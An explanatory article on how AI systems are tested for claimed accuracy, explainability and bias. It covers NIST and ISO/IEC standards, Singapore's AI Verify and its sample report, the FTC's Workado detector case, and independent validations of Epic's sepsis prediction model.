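# Standardised testing of AI systems for claimed performance, explainability and unintended bias

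## What a standardised AI test consists of

A standardised AI test is a fixed procedure for checking a specific property of an AI system, documented in enough detail for another tester to repeat it. Banks run such tests on models that score loan applicants, government laboratories run them on face recognition software, and AI companies run them on chatbots. Testers mostly want to know whether the system performs as well as its maker claims, whether anyone can explain how it reaches its decisions, and whether it treats some groups of people worse than others without anyone intending it to.

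*Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "testing" in a narrower sense than everyday speech. Evaluation means judging a system against criteria, and testing is a type of evaluation that measures a defined characteristic by a specified, repeatable procedure. Counting how many questions from a fixed set a chatbot answers correctly is a test, while interviewing people about the chatbot is evaluation but not testing. The draft also separates two purposes of evaluation. Verification checks that a system matches its specification, and validation checks that it suits its intended use. An essay-marking system could match its specification exactly and still be useless to a school whose pupils write in their second language.

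### The parts of a test

A complete test has five parts. The claim is a statement about the system that a test can confirm or refute, such as "98% accurate on English essays". A description like "fair and trustworthy" becomes a claim only when somebody names a measurement that would count against it. The test data are the inputs the tester feeds to the system, usually each paired with a known outcome, which is the correct answer or the real-world result. The metric is the formula that turns the outputs into a number, and the pass mark is the number the system must reach. The report records these four parts and the result, so that someone who was not present can judge the result.

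Real tests often lack one of the five. Without a claim, the score confirms nothing specific, and without a pass mark, the reader has to decide whether the score is good enough. The order also matters, because a team that chooses its pass mark after seeing the score can always choose one that the system has already reached. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for UK government departments, has teams write down their target values, such as the error rate they will tolerate or the response time they need, at the planning stage, before they have a model to test.

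### Why learned systems are harder to test than ordinary software

A programmer writes the rule for a program that adds 9% tax to a bill. A tester can work out the right answer by hand, and a single wrong answer means the program has a fault. The developers of a learned system instead give a training algorithm thousands of past cases, and the algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit them, so nobody writes the rules.

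This leaves the tester without correct answers to check the system's outputs against. In a technical report for software testers, ISO/IEC (2020), two international standards bodies that publish jointly, call this the test oracle problem and rank it as the main challenge. Testers find it hard to determine the expected result, and therefore whether the system has passed. For example, no specification contains the right answer for a loan applicant. The bank takes years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. ISO/IEC describe a partial remedy called back-to-back testing, in which the tester runs the same inputs through a second system and treats its outputs as the expected ones. This exposes disagreements between the two systems, but not mistakes that both make.

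A learned system will make some mistakes even when it works as well as hoped, so one wrong answer shows little about how well it performs. The tester needs many cases, and the result is the rate of mistakes. Some systems give different outputs for the same input on different runs, so their rate varies slightly between runs.

Engineers usually test the units of a complicated program separately and then test how they fit together, but NIST warns in its outline that this is often difficult with AI. A neural network doesn't have separate components for income and age, and people who build a product on someone else's model may know very little about how that model was developed. Testers therefore do much of their work by entering whole cases and examining the outputs. NIST expects many findings to be probabilistic and treats them as specific to the time of the test. A credit model that a bank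 tested in a boom may err far more often in a recession, even if its code hasn't changed. Under the UK framework, teams therefore retest after new data, a new model release or a change to the software around the model.

Standards bodies have published more guidance on how to construct tests than actual tests. A technical specification from ISO/IEC (2025) explains how existing software-testing standards apply to AI systems and adds specialist tests for data quality and for models. NIST's outline rules out detailed technical prescriptions for now because the field is moving too fast. NIST's later draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments customised to their own aims. Two companies can therefore both follow a recognised standard and share vocabulary, process and paperwork, yet run quite different tests.

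### AI Verify

In May 2022, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a testing framework with a software toolkit that companies can download and run. The launch announcement, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (Ministry of Communications and Information, 2022), described it as a way for developers and owners to check the claimed performance of their systems through standardised tests. The Infocomm Media Development Authority and the Personal Data Protection Commission built it. Ten companies, including Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines, had tried it or commented on it before the launch.

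The ministry's announcement said that AI Verify "does not define ethical standards". It validates what developers and owners claim about their own systems, but does not guarantee that a system is safe or free of bias. Companies run the tests themselves, which keeps their models and data in-house. They also set their own benchmarks, according to *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article about the launch on the OECD's AI policy site. The tests therefore have "no pass or fail", as the AI Verify Foundation puts it in *AI Verify Primer* (2023), a one-page summary for prospective users.

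Of the five parts of a test, the toolkit supplies the metrics and the report, and the company brings the claim, the test data and the pass mark, if it has one. The framework allows for recognised pass marks, which regulators or industry bodies might define. *AI Verify*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that the first version included none because AI and the methods for testing it were changing so quickly, and that the Singapore agency meant to collect suitable values as more companies used the framework.

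AI Verify launched with eight principles and later expanded to eleven: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and benefit to society and the environment. Companies assess themselves against these through technical tests and process checks. A technical test runs the system on chosen inputs and measures its outputs. In a process check, the company reviews documents for evidence that it followed a stated practice. For fairness, the technical test compares the model's errors between groups of people, while in one of the process checks the company confirms that it has a written strategy for choosing the fairness metric. The toolkit has technical tests only for explainability, robustness and fairness. Companies assess the other eight principles, including safety and security, through process checks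 alone.

The toolkit handles conventional predictive models, and its technical tests treat the model as a black box. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* explains that the user loads a saved model file and a dataset, and the software runs the tests. The foundation made the code public in June 2023 and extended the framework to generative AI in May 2025, according to the timeline in its *AI Verify Testing Framework*. The foundation has also begun to accredit outside firms as testers.

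### Four outcomes of a yes/no prediction

Much of a test report is based on four counts. Suppose a bank tests a model on 100 past loans, of which 20 ended in default and 80 were repaid. The model predicts default, so a "positive" is a borrower it marks as a future defaulter. It gives each borrower a score and flags everyone above a cut-off, called the decision threshold. In this test, it flags 25 people.

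| | Borrower defaulted (20) | Borrower repaid (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the borrower (25) | 15 true positives | 10 false positives |
| Model does not flag the borrower (75) | 5 false negatives | 70 true negatives |

Testers call this table a confusion matrix. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that were correct, here (15 + 70) / 100, or 85%. That sounds respectable until one notices that a model that flagged nobody would reach 80% and catch no defaulters at all. The other rates each look at one row or one column of the table:

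- The true positive rate is the share of real positive cases that the model marks positive: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of real negative cases that the model marks positive: 10 of 80, or 12.5%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of positive decisions that are correct: 15 of 25, or 60%. The remaining 40% is the false discovery rate.
- The negative predictive value is the share of negative decisions that are correct: 70 of 75, or about 93%.

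A false positive rate of 12.5% and a false discovery rate of 40% are easy to confuse because both are calculated from the same ten wrongly flagged borrowers. The false positive rate is the chance that a reliable borrower is flagged, while the false discovery rate is the chance that a flag is wrong.

All of these numbers depend on the decision threshold, so they can change even when the model doesn't. If the bank lowers the threshold until the model flags 42 borrowers, the model might catch 18 of the 20 defaulters and wrongly flag 24 of the 80 reliable borrowers. The true positive rate would then rise to 90% and the false positive rate to 30%, while the positive predictive value would fall to 43%.

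To look for bias, a tester calculates one of these rates separately for each group and compares the results. A rate used this way is called a parity metric. Suppose half of the 100 borrowers are women, and ten women and ten men defaulted. At the original threshold, the model catches 8 of the defaulting women and 7 of the defaulting men, and it wrongly flags 8 of the 40 reliable women but only 2 of the 40 reliable men. The gap is 10 percentage points in true positive rates and 15 in false positive rates. Positive predictive value is 50% for women and 78% for men, a gap of 28 points, while negative predictive value is 94% for women and 93% for men. A tester could truthfully report a gap of about 1 point or 28 points, depending on the metric.

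### The sample report

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a 71-page example of what the toolkit produces. It covers the credit-risk model of a fictional ABC Company. The model is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted inputs, and it uses eight facts about a loan and its applicant to predict whether the applicant will default. The results are based on mock data, so they are not evidence about any real lender, but they show how such a report works and how a reader might misread one.

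A line near the front of the report lists "tests successfully run" as 3 out of 3. The next two lines give the number of tests that failed to complete and the number that the user skipped, both zero. "Successfully" therefore means only that the tests finished, and a model that got every applicant wrong would have the same count.

The 85 process checks come next, with 32 answered "yes", 29 "no" and 24 "not applicable". A "yes" means that the company has documentary evidence of the practice, and a "no" means that it has not implemented the practice, which may leave a risk for it to assess. In the specimen, the explanations are placeholder text and the answers mostly rotate through the three options, so the wording of the checks is more informative than the totals. One check is whether a company that uses an outside vendor's model has evidence that it assessed the vendor's accuracy claim on its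 own test set. The specimen answer is "no", but even a "yes" would show only that the company ran such a test, without showing how accurate the model was.

For the explainability test, the toolkit used SHAP, a common method for computing attributions, which measure how much each input contributed to a prediction. The test produced a chart that ranks all eight inputs by their average contribution. Loan amount comes first, followed by income, age, gender and race.

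The chart shows that gender and race feed into the model, but the accompanying text does not comment on this. It advises the company to consider sharing the factors with its stakeholders, or grouping them into more generic categories if disclosure would compromise confidential information. Yet later in the same document, a process check under fairness describes sensitive features as ones "that models should be prohibited from being trained on", and the specimen answer to that check is "not applicable". The toolkit has no rule that connects the chart's finding to the check. According to the annex, the test determines only whether explanations "can be generated" for a model, so a human reader has to notice any problems the explanations reveal.

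The robustness test measured the model's accuracy on 2,500 samples, then measured it again after altering the samples to make the model change its answers. Accuracy fell from 50% to 26%. The report treats this as a large fall and recommends ways to make the model more robust, such as adding noise to the training data. It does not discuss the initial 50%, which is no better than random guessing on a yes/no question. The model would clearly have failed against a claim such as "the model is at least 80% accurate", but the report contains no accuracy claim or pass mark.

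The 26% is also somewhat suspect. The toolkit used a technique called Boundary Attack, which adds a great deal of noise to a case until the model gets it wrong, then removes as much noise as it can while keeping the answer wrong. Researchers designed it for images, which remain recognisable with a little noise, but altering a row in a table of applicants can produce unrealistic values. In the specimen's one example, an applicant aged 86, with gender coded as 1, race coded as 2 and an income of 64,570, becomes an applicant aged 0, with a gender of about 233,600 and a race of about 37,768. The prediction flips, but no bank would ever receive such an application. The annex cautions that the method is not well tested on tabular data, but only some 57 pages after the headline result. It also gives the rate of successful alteration as 100%, which is hard to reconcile with 26% accuracy. If the model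 had got every altered case wrong, accuracy would have been zero, and if every prediction had flipped, it would have stayed at 50%. Presumably the rate counts something else. The sentence just below the two accuracy figures, "The performance for both datasets are the same", is wrong.

For the fairness test, the user selected gender as the sensitive feature and the gaps in false discovery rate and negative predictive value as the metrics. The toolkit computed each metric twice, once with each of the model's two possible answers as the positive one. The gaps were 0.04 and 0.01 in false discovery rate, and 0.006 and 0.026 in negative predictive value.

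These small gaps offer little reassurance, because the model performed about as well as a coin toss. A coin toss would wrongly flag half of the reliable women and half of the reliable men, which is equal treatment but useless. The annex's figures are also inconsistent. False discovery rate and positive predictive value always add up to 100%, so a gap in one must equal the gap in the other, but the annex gives 0.04 for the first and 0.026 for the second, for the same model, groups and class. The annex also swaps two definitions, describing the false negative rate as the share of errors among actual negatives, which is the false positive rate. In the 100-loan example, a reader who followed the annex would calculate 10 out of 80 instead of the correct 5 out of 20.

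The principle and the test also differ in another way. The report's overview explains fairness partly as the system making the same decision "even if an attribute is changed". A perturbation test would examine this directly by changing only an applicant's gender, for example, and checking whether the decision changes. The toolkit's technical test instead compares error rates between groups, and a model can do well on one test and badly on the other. The same-decision idea appears only as a process check, where the company records whether it has evidence of having done such an assessment.

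The company decides how to act on the results. If it considers a gap "negligible and acceptable", the report recommends no further action. If not, the report suggests reviewing the data, reviewing the model or correcting the model's outputs afterwards. The document sets no limit on the size of an acceptable gap. This follows from the decision in 2022 to set no ethical standards. There is a case for that decision, since a gap that is tolerable in a film recommender may be intolerable in lending, and the software cannot detect which kind of system it is testing. The drawback is that the company interprets its own results and has the most to gain from a favourable interpretation.

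The 2025 edition of the framework keeps this arrangement. The system's owner chooses the fairness metric, and for generative AI the owner, the product manager or the risk team may decide whether the scores are acceptable. The AI Verify Foundation has given the owner more discretion over how far a model's outputs may differ when it receives the same input twice. The 2023 checklist set a statistical limit, which was 1.96 standard deviations for normally distributed data. The current version requires only that the outputs fall within limits the owner accepts.

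## Checking a stated accuracy figure

The specimen report from AI Verify contained no accuracy claim. Advertisements often contain one, but without the details a tester would need to check it. Suppose a company sells software that judges whether a person or a chatbot wrote a text, and advertises it as "98% accurate". Somebody has to settle five details before anyone can test that claim.

| Detail | What "98% accurate" leaves open | A version that a tester can check |
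|---|---|---|
| Task | Does the software judge whole texts or single sentences? | It sorts whole texts into "AI-written" and "human-written" |
| Population | What kind of text, by whom, and from which chatbots? | English essays of 300 to 1,000 words by secondary-school pupils, and essays by two named chatbots on the same topics |
| Metric | 98% of what? | A true positive rate and a true negative rate of at least 98% each |
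| Decision threshold | How high must the score be before the software flags a text? | 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, fixed before the test |
| Version | Which release, with which settings? | Release 3.2 with default settings |

The true negative rate is the share of real negative cases that the model leaves unflagged, or 100% minus the false positive rate. Accuracy is a weighted average of the true positive and true negative rates, and the weights depend on the mix of cases in the test data:

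accuracy = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × true negative rate

Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of cases that are actually positive. If chatbots wrote 5% of the test texts, a detector that catches only 60% of those and never flags a human-written text is 98% accurate. These details will matter to more companies because the EU's AI Act requires accuracy figures to be declared for high-risk systems.

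### The Workado case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, brought a case over a similar slogan. Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell human text from AI text with 98.3% accuracy, whether the AI was ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude or Bard. It aimed the product mainly at advertisers, marketers, students and other writers, and from September 2023 offered unlimited use for $49 a month.

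According to the FTC's August 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had neither built nor tested the underlying model. It used a freely available one that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. The students trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They then tested it on new academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two, and published all the results. Workado advertised the result for academic text. Its customers mostly submitted non-academic text, on which the students' best accuracy was 74.5% and the model correctly identified only 53.2% of AI-written text.

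The 98.3% was a real test result, but for different kinds of text. The model had learned to tell ChatGPT's abstracts from researchers' abstracts, and a blog post or an advertisement resembles neither. Workado also named several AI systems in its claim, although the students had generated text only with ChatGPT. The product's task was slightly different too. It coloured each sentence of a customer's text red, orange or green, while the students had measured how often the model chose correctly between two categories.

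The FTC itself used the term "accuracy" loosely. Its press release gave 53% as the product's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, and an official compared the product to a coin toss, but 53.2% is the true positive rate. A coin toss would also flag half of all human-written texts, and the model probably flagged far fewer. If the 74.5% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model did not flag about 96% of the human texts. That is the figure a student worried about a false accusation needs, while the 53% is more useful to a teacher looking for chatbot essays.

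CyberScoop reported that Workado settled without formally acknowledging wrongdoing, and the FTC finalised the order by a 3–0 vote. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes the terms. Workado may not make claims about how well it detects AI-made text, images or video unless it has evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". It must keep that evidence and post a description of it on its website within a day of making a claim. It must also notify eligible customers of the settlement and file compliance reports, the first after one year. Most of the order lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $53,088. The FTC set no minimum accuracy, so Workado may keep selling a detector that catches 53% of AI text as long as it doesn't advertise 98%.

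### Base rates

Suppose a detector really has a true positive rate and a true negative rate of 98% on school essays. A school district runs it on 10,000 essays, of which chatbots wrote 5%, or 500. The detector flags 490 of those, along with 190 (2%) of the 9,500 essays that pupils wrote themselves. Of the 680 flagged essays, 490 are AI-written, so the positive predictive value is 72%, and the other 28% are pupils' own work.

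The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (prevalence × true positive rate) / (prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

For the same detector, the result changes greatly with the prevalence:

| Share of essays that chatbots wrote | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 20% | 92% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 1% | 33% |

Testers often use equal numbers of positive and negative cases, because this measures both kinds of error efficiently. The positive predictive value from such a test is far higher than it would be in a school where few pupils cheat. The true positive and true negative rates carry over better, provided the essays are similar. With both rates and a local estimate of prevalence, a buyer can calculate the other measures, which an accuracy figure alone does not allow.

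### How many cases a test needs

If the detector classifies 196 of 200 texts correctly, its observed accuracy is 98%. Another 200 texts would probably give a slightly different figure. Testers can express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true accuracy in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. For 196 out of 200, a standard method called the Wilson interval gives a range of about 95.0% to 99.2%. The result is therefore consistent with an error rate as high as one text in 20 or as low as one in 125.

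The simpler textbook formula is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of cases. Here it gives 96.1% to 99.9%, and the lower limit is too high. The formula fails for a perfect score because the interval has zero width. The Wilson method gives a lower limit of 98.1% for 200 correct answers out of 200.

The simple formula is still useful for planning. To estimate a rate near 98% to within one percentage point either way, a tester needs 1.96² × 0.98 × 0.02 / 0.01², or about 750 cases. Estimating it to within half a point takes four times as many, about 3,000.

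These counts apply separately to each rate. Only AI-written texts count towards the true positive rate, and a random sample of 750 essays with 5% prevalence has about 38 of them. To estimate that rate to within a percentage point, the tester would need about 15,000 random essays or would have to collect AI-written essays separately. The formulas also assume that cases are independent. Two hundred essays by 20 pupils contain less information than 200 essays by 200 pupils, because if a pupil's style causes the detector to misclassify one essay, it will probably misclassify others by the same pupil.

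A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. The Norwegian students used large datasets, so the interval around Workado's 98.3% was presumably narrow, but a marketing firm could not have used it to judge accuracy on marketing copy.

### Precision, recall, F1, the area under the curve and calibration

Machine-learning papers call the positive predictive value "precision" and the true positive rate "recall". Medical papers call the true positive rate "sensitivity" and the true negative rate "specificity". *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compares 32 metrics, including these, and calculates all of them for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The test data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

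Doctors can use ADNEX to choose between conservative and advanced surgery. A commonly recommended threshold is a 10% probability of cancer, which reflects a judgement that up to nine unnecessary advanced operations are acceptable for each one on a woman who has cancer. At this threshold, the model flagged 414 of the women with cancer and missed 20. It also flagged 164 women with benign tumours and correctly left 296 unflagged.

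| Metric | What it measures | ADNEX | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are correct | 79% | One outcome is rare, or one kind of mistake is much worse |
| Precision | Share of flags that are correct | 72% | Prevalence differs between the test and real use |
| Recall | Share of real positive cases flagged | 95% | Nobody reports the false positives; flagging everyone scores 100% |
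| F1 | A combination of precision and recall | 0.82 | True negatives matter, as they do in most medical decisions |
| Area under the ROC curve | Chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one | 0.91 | Readers take it as evidence that the probabilities or the decisions are right |
| Observed / expected cases | Real positive cases divided by the number the model predicted | 1.23 | Overestimates for some people cancel out underestimates for others |

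F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The formula leaves out true negatives, so the result depends on which outcome the tester calls positive. The bank's model in the 100-loan example had 15 true positives, 10 false positives and 5 false negatives, which gives an F1 of 0.67. If the tester instead counts repayment as the positive outcome, the same predictions give an F1 of 0.90. Van Calster and colleagues applied two tests to the 32 metrics, and F1 was the only one that failed both. The first test was whether a model with the correct probabilities gets the best expected score. The second was whether the metric either leaves out how serious each kind of error is or accounts for it properly.

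The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every decision threshold, and the area under it (AUC) sums up the curve in one number. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.91 means that if a doctor picked one woman with cancer and one without at random, the model would give the first a higher score 91% of the time. It doesn't mean that 91% of decisions are correct. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although doctors using the 10% threshold would then recommend advanced surgery to nobody.

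Experts disagree about how suitable the AUC is when positive cases are rare. In a 2022 technical specification on testing classifiers, ISO/IEC advise that a precision-recall curve is more suitable. Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" and object that the area under the precision-recall curve changes with prevalence and has no clear interpretation. Their theoretical argument seems stronger, but ISO/IEC's concern is valid, since a model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms. Reporting the AUC together with the positive predictive value at the threshold in use addresses both concerns.

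Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the borrowers to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk of default, about 20% will default. ADNEX's probabilities for the 894 women added up to about 353 cancers, but 434 of the women had cancer, so on average the model underestimated the risk. An average can hide errors, because a model may overestimate the risk for some people and underestimate it for others. Testers therefore draw a calibration plot, which compares the predicted risk with the observed frequency at each level of risk. A common summary of the plot is the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency across groups of cases. Its value depends on how the cases are grouped.

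When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the ADNEX model to fit the new data better, its accuracy and F1 got markedly worse. The recalibration raised many of the probabilities, so more women with benign tumours crossed the 10% threshold. Someone choosing between the two versions by accuracy would have picked the less well calibrated one. Accuracy gives a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation equal weight, but the reason for using a 10% threshold is that a missed cancer is worse.

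They recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the scores for people with and without the disease, and a measure of practical value such as net benefit. Net benefit subtracts false positives, weighted by how bad they are, from true positives. At a threshold of 10%, each false positive counts as a ninth of a true positive, so ADNEX scores (414 − 164/9) / 894, or 0.44. Giving all the women advanced surgery would score 0.43. Nearly half of these patients had cancer, and at this threshold the model was only slightly better than treating everyone, despite its high AUC of 0.91.

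### What ISO/IEC TS 4213 asks for

ISO/IEC's specification *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), or TS 4213, covers models that sort inputs into categories. ISO/IEC divide an assessment into five steps: choose the task, specify the metrics, run the evaluation, collect the outputs and generate the results. They also define the usual metrics and warn that accuracy alone can be inappropriate when one category dominates the data and other cases are rare.

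Most of the detail concerns ways a test can make a model look better than it is. Testers must not use any sample that also appears in the training data, and they must test all the models in a comparison on the same data. Developers must not use the test data to adjust a model's settings. ISO/IEC states these rules as requirements ("shall"). It only recommends ("should") that the test data represent the system's intended use, which is where Workado went wrong.

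An accuracy figure can be too high even when the test samples are kept out of the training data. ISO/IEC give the example of a model that distinguishes native from non-native Spanish speakers, with several recordings of each person. If some of a person's recordings are in the training data and others are in the test data, the model can recognise the voice and recall the answer, and it will do worse on new speakers. Keeping all of a person's recordings in the same dataset prevents this. ISO/IEC also describe a channel effect, where the model learns how the data were collected instead of what they show. If all the cat pictures are sharp and all the dog pictures are blurred, a model can score well by checking sharpness.

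ISO/IEC also recommend that testers establish reliable known outcomes, which can be hard in fields like medicine where experts often disagree. They suggest measuring how much the people who label the data agree. Testers should report any known channel effects in the training data and the training settings for each model. They should not present cross-validation results as the performance of the finished model, because cross-validation repeatedly trains on most of a dataset and tests on the rest, so each round tests a slightly different model from the one the company will sell.

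A draft replacement, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), was registered on 29 May 2026. It also covers models that predict quantities, group similar items or recommend things.

### External validation and the Epic Sepsis Model

Developers usually test a model on data from the same source as its training data, which is called internal validation. In an external validation, testers use data from people in a different place, time or setting. A hospital that buys a model is in effect a new setting, so external validation is the closest it can get to testing the vendor's claim before relying on the model.

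The best-known example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems includes the model in its electronic record software, which many US hospitals use. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

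In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They compared the model's scores with patient outcomes for 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports a true positive rate of 33%, a true negative rate of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12% at the hospital's own decision threshold, which was within Epic's suggested range. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

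These counts work out to an accuracy of about 80%. A model that never raised an alert would have reached 93%.

Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", and that doctors and nurses on the wards would use a higher one with fewer false positives. It also said that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

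The argument about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have caught at most the same 33% of sepsis cases, and probably fewer. The threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which covers all thresholds. The argument about the 183 patients is better, since a model that only confirms what doctors already suspect is of little use. But those patients were 7% of the sepsis cases, and staff would have had to look at about 38 flagged patients to find each one. The tuning objection was harder to settle with the data from 2021.

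Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how each side defined the known outcome. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Both figures can therefore be correct, but a hospital wants a warning before its doctors notice the problem, and the Michigan figure is much closer to measuring how well the tool provides one.

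### Later versions and similar tools

Other hospitals tested the same version. In a study of nine hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* links the weaker results to hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

*Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 external validations of Epic's models and compared the results with the company's own figures.

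| What the Epic model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Death within a set period (end-of-life care) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Death in intensive care (one outside study) | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The outside figures are lower in every row, but only by about a point for deterioration and intensive care, so a vendor's figure isn't always badly inflated. Patel and colleagues also found that results varied so much between hospitals that the averages are a poor guide to any one hospital's results. Some of the outside studies covered special groups, such as cancer or COVID-19 patients, which explains some of the variation.

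In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which is a different type of model that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use across 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84.

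Most of the alerts were still false. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases, and the positive predictive value was then between 13% and 26%. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC but a positive predictive value of 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUC of 0.85 but a positive predictive value of 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients as at MetroHealth. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at one site to 37 at another on a scale of 0 to 100. A hospital that copied its threshold from a neighbour could therefore miss many cases or send its nurses too many alerts.

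Two features of the study make the model look better than it might on the wards. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour for patients without a blood count, and they left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remainder, or about 42% of all cases. The alerts may also have affected which patients were counted as having sepsis, because the study's definition required orders for a culture and antibiotics, and a doctor who sees an alert is more likely to order both. Wong and colleagues considered this and found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring.

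Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Staff did not see the scores, so alerts couldn't influence the outcomes. The AUC was 0.86 or 0.62, depending on what the researchers counted as one case.

The researchers got an AUC of 0.86 by giving each hospital stay a single score. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. This method is common, but it relies on knowing when sepsis will begin, which nobody knows at the time. It also ignores false alarms earlier in the stays of patients who later developed sepsis. The researchers got 0.62 by going through each stay hour by hour, taking the highest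 score of the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. The positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or from roughly six false alerts per true one to 24. When they simulated the common practice of silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC dropped to 0.53.

The hour-by-hour result is closer to a nurse's experience of the system, but it isn't conclusive. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, with a 12-hour window, and got 0.75 to 0.85. Local tuning may explain some of the difference, as may Tuttle and colleagues' method of calculating the AUC separately for each hour of the stay and averaging the results. On Epic's earlier objection about tuning, an untuned version reached 0.86 per stay, well within the range of the tuned ones, which suggests that tuning was not the main reason the second version did better.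 However, the hospitals differed, and none of these studies ran the tuned and untuned models on the same patients.

### Robustness to altered inputs

In external validation, the inputs change in whatever ways the new hospital happens to differ, whereas in a robustness test the tester changes them on purpose and records how far the metric falls at the same decision threshold.

The same cases go through the model before and after the alteration, so the tester can compare the results case by case. Suppose 12 of 200 texts go from right to wrong and 2 go from wrong to right, which lowers accuracy by five percentage points. McNemar's test, one of the significance tests in TS 4213, leaves out the 186 texts whose result stayed the same and calculates how likely a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would be by chance. That probability is a little over 1%, so the drop is probably real.

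How far accuracy drops depends on the alteration. The picture classifier that had learned to check sharpness would lose most of its accuracy if a tester blurred the cats, but it might lose very little if the tester rotated them. For a text detector, a tester could add typing errors, swap words for synonyms or have another chatbot rewrite every sentence. Workado advertised a paid version that could turn AI text into "undetectable AI content". If that was true, a robustness test with the company's own rewriting tool would have shown that the detector missed nearly all AI text, while a test with a few random typing errors might have shown almost no change in accuracy.

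The result also depends on whether the tester alters the inputs at random or searches for changes that fool the model. Random changes simulate ordinary flaws in the data, such as a blurred scan or a mistyped income, while a search simulates a deliberate attack. The outcome of a search depends on how large a change the tester allows and how many attempts the software gets. Almost any model will fail if these limits are loose enough, as in AI Verify's specimen report, where they allowed an applicant aged 0.

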